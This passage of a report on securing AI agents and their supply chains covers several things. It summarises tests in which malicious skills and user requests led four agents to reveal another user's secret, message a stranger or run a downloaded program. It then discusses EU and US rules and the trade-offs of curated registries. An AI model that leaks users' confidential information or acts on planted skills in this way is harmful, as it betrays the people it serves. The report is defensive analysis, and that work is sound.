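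Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person asked the agent for a secret that another user had told it. In the other, someone made the agent send a message to a stranger. Reading conversations and sending messages are normal functions of an agent, so sandboxing the machine doesn't prevent their misuse. If the bookkeeper's whole office shared one agent, a colleague might be able to get salary information she had given it.

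Five of the 16 attacks began with a malicious skill, which makes them the most relevant to shared components. They succeeded in 14 of the 15 cases where they applied, failing only on IronClaw. On NemoClaw, a skill could still download and run a program, although the container would probably have kept that program away from the user's files. Isolation seems to limit the damage from a malicious skill better than it prevents the attack.

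The main test used one open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.5, without adapting their prompts, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. On IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six. The researchers conclude that the choice of model hardly affects many of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw but understates the difference for OpenClaw, though a more persistent attacker might have narrowed the gap.

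All four agents put every tool result into the same prompt, so none of them isolated one tool's data from another's. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a fresh context with only the information it needs, but they did not build or test this. The approach would suit converting a currency better than comparing an invoice with a contract, because the model has to see both documents to compare them.

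Network rules have a similar limit. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) points out that a firewall can't detect the intent behind a message, while a model's safety filter can't predict what a tool call will lead to. A firewall that allows the bookkeeper's agent to contact her accounting service will also let through a request to pay the wrong supplier.

### Guidelines and law

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of the main risks in various kinds of software, including agents and their skills. Kraishan notes that its list for applications built on language models ranks supply-chain compromise among the highest risks. The lists have no legal force, but a customer can write one into a contract or an auditor can use it as a checklist. They mainly describe risks, so a product whose maker claims to address every item may still protect its users poorly.

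In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on securing agents, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The announcement set out a programme of work but placed no duties on registries or publishers. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Most of their other duties, such as designing products securely and providing security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. Fines for serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent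 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act treats people differently according to what they do with a component:

- A volunteer who publishes a free skill and makes no money from it is generally outside the Act.
- An open-source steward, such as a foundation that gives lasting support to software intended for commercial use, has lighter duties. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't fine it.
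- A company that sells a product containing the volunteer's code is a manufacturer. It must take care that the code doesn't make the product insecure, and must report any vulnerability it finds to the code's maintainer.
- A company that only uses an agent in its own office has no manufacturer's duties under the Act, though it still has to follow data protection law.

This puts most of the burden on businesses that earn money from the code, which seems fair to volunteers. But it leaves gaps for agents. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a skill written entirely in plain language counts. A stranger's remote MCP server may also fall outside the Act if it is only an online service and not part of a product someone sells. And if the bookkeeper installs a free skill herself, there may be no manufacturer responsible for it.

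### What each rule would cost

| Rule | Failure it would address | Main cost | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed releases with provenance | Fake releases uploaded with a stolen token | Changes to how volunteers build and publish | Publishers, registries and installers |
| Fixed copies in the registry | Files replaced after review | Storage, and a review of every update | Registries |
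| Versioned tool definitions | Tool descriptions poisoned after approval | Repeated approvals for harmless edits | Registries and agent developers |
| Enforced permissions | Scripts that read keys or upload files without need | More work for publishers, and more prompts for users | Format maintainers, publishers and agent developers |
| Isolation | Malicious or careless code that reaches the rest of the machine | Set-up work, and some tools that stop working | Agent developers |
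| Strangers' settings off by default | Shared prompts that redirect data, the reason LangSmith's software kit now blocks public prompts | An extra step for people who want the settings | Prompt hubs and frameworks |

Isolation is probably the easiest of these to introduce quickly, because an agent's developer can turn it on without waiting for thousands of publishers. Signing is among the hardest, because an installer that rejects unsigned skills would reject nearly everything until most publishers sign.

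### Curated and open registries

A registry also has to decide how much to check before it lists a component. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared three marketplaces in March 2026, ClawHub reviewed skills and hosted them itself. Skills Directory and skills.sh both linked to outside repositories, but Skills Directory moderated submissions while skills.sh used an open model.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, "quite permissive". It says that the registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A working server with a serious security flaw can therefore stay listed.

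The fake Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, which is an argument for curation. Most people won't read a skill's files, so a reviewer who does could protect thousands of users. But reviews can miss malicious skills, and Unit 42 found five on ClawHub months after screening began there. PyPI lets almost anyone publish, yet the Paperclip attacker's packages were detected there quickly, which suggests that monitoring may matter as much as limits on who can publish.

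Careful review also takes a lot of time. In March, skills.sh listed 86,800 skills. At ten minutes each, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read them all once, not counting updates.

Some of that work would fall on volunteers. A developer who wrote a skill in an evening may be willing to turn on multi-factor login, but is less likely to manage signing keys, justify every permission and wait a week for approval of a small correction. If the official marketplace requires all this, the developer may stop publishing or share the skill somewhere with no checks. Registries can reduce the work through automation. For example, the build service can sign each release so that the developer never handles a key.

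Curation also gives power to whoever runs the catalogue. A company that controlled the only approved source of tools could reject a competitor's server or favour its own, and any tool it approved by mistake would reach everybody. Large companies already have a lot of influence over the rules. The group that discusses MCP's tool labels includes Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which build both agents and servers. They have the necessary experience, and there is no evidence that they have used the group to exclude anyone, but volunteers would have to follow rules written largely by these firms.

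MCP's official registry accepts almost any server whose publisher can prove control of its name. Other organisations can use its listings to build stricter catalogues with their own moderation policies. A bank could limit its staff to 50 servers it has reviewed, while a hobbyist could use the full list. This avoids a single gatekeeper and seems better than making one registry suit everyone.

It works less well for the bookkeeper, who has no security department to choose a catalogue for her. She will probably use whichever one her agent opens first. The agent's developer could have it open a reviewed catalogue first and let her switch to the full list if she needs something else.
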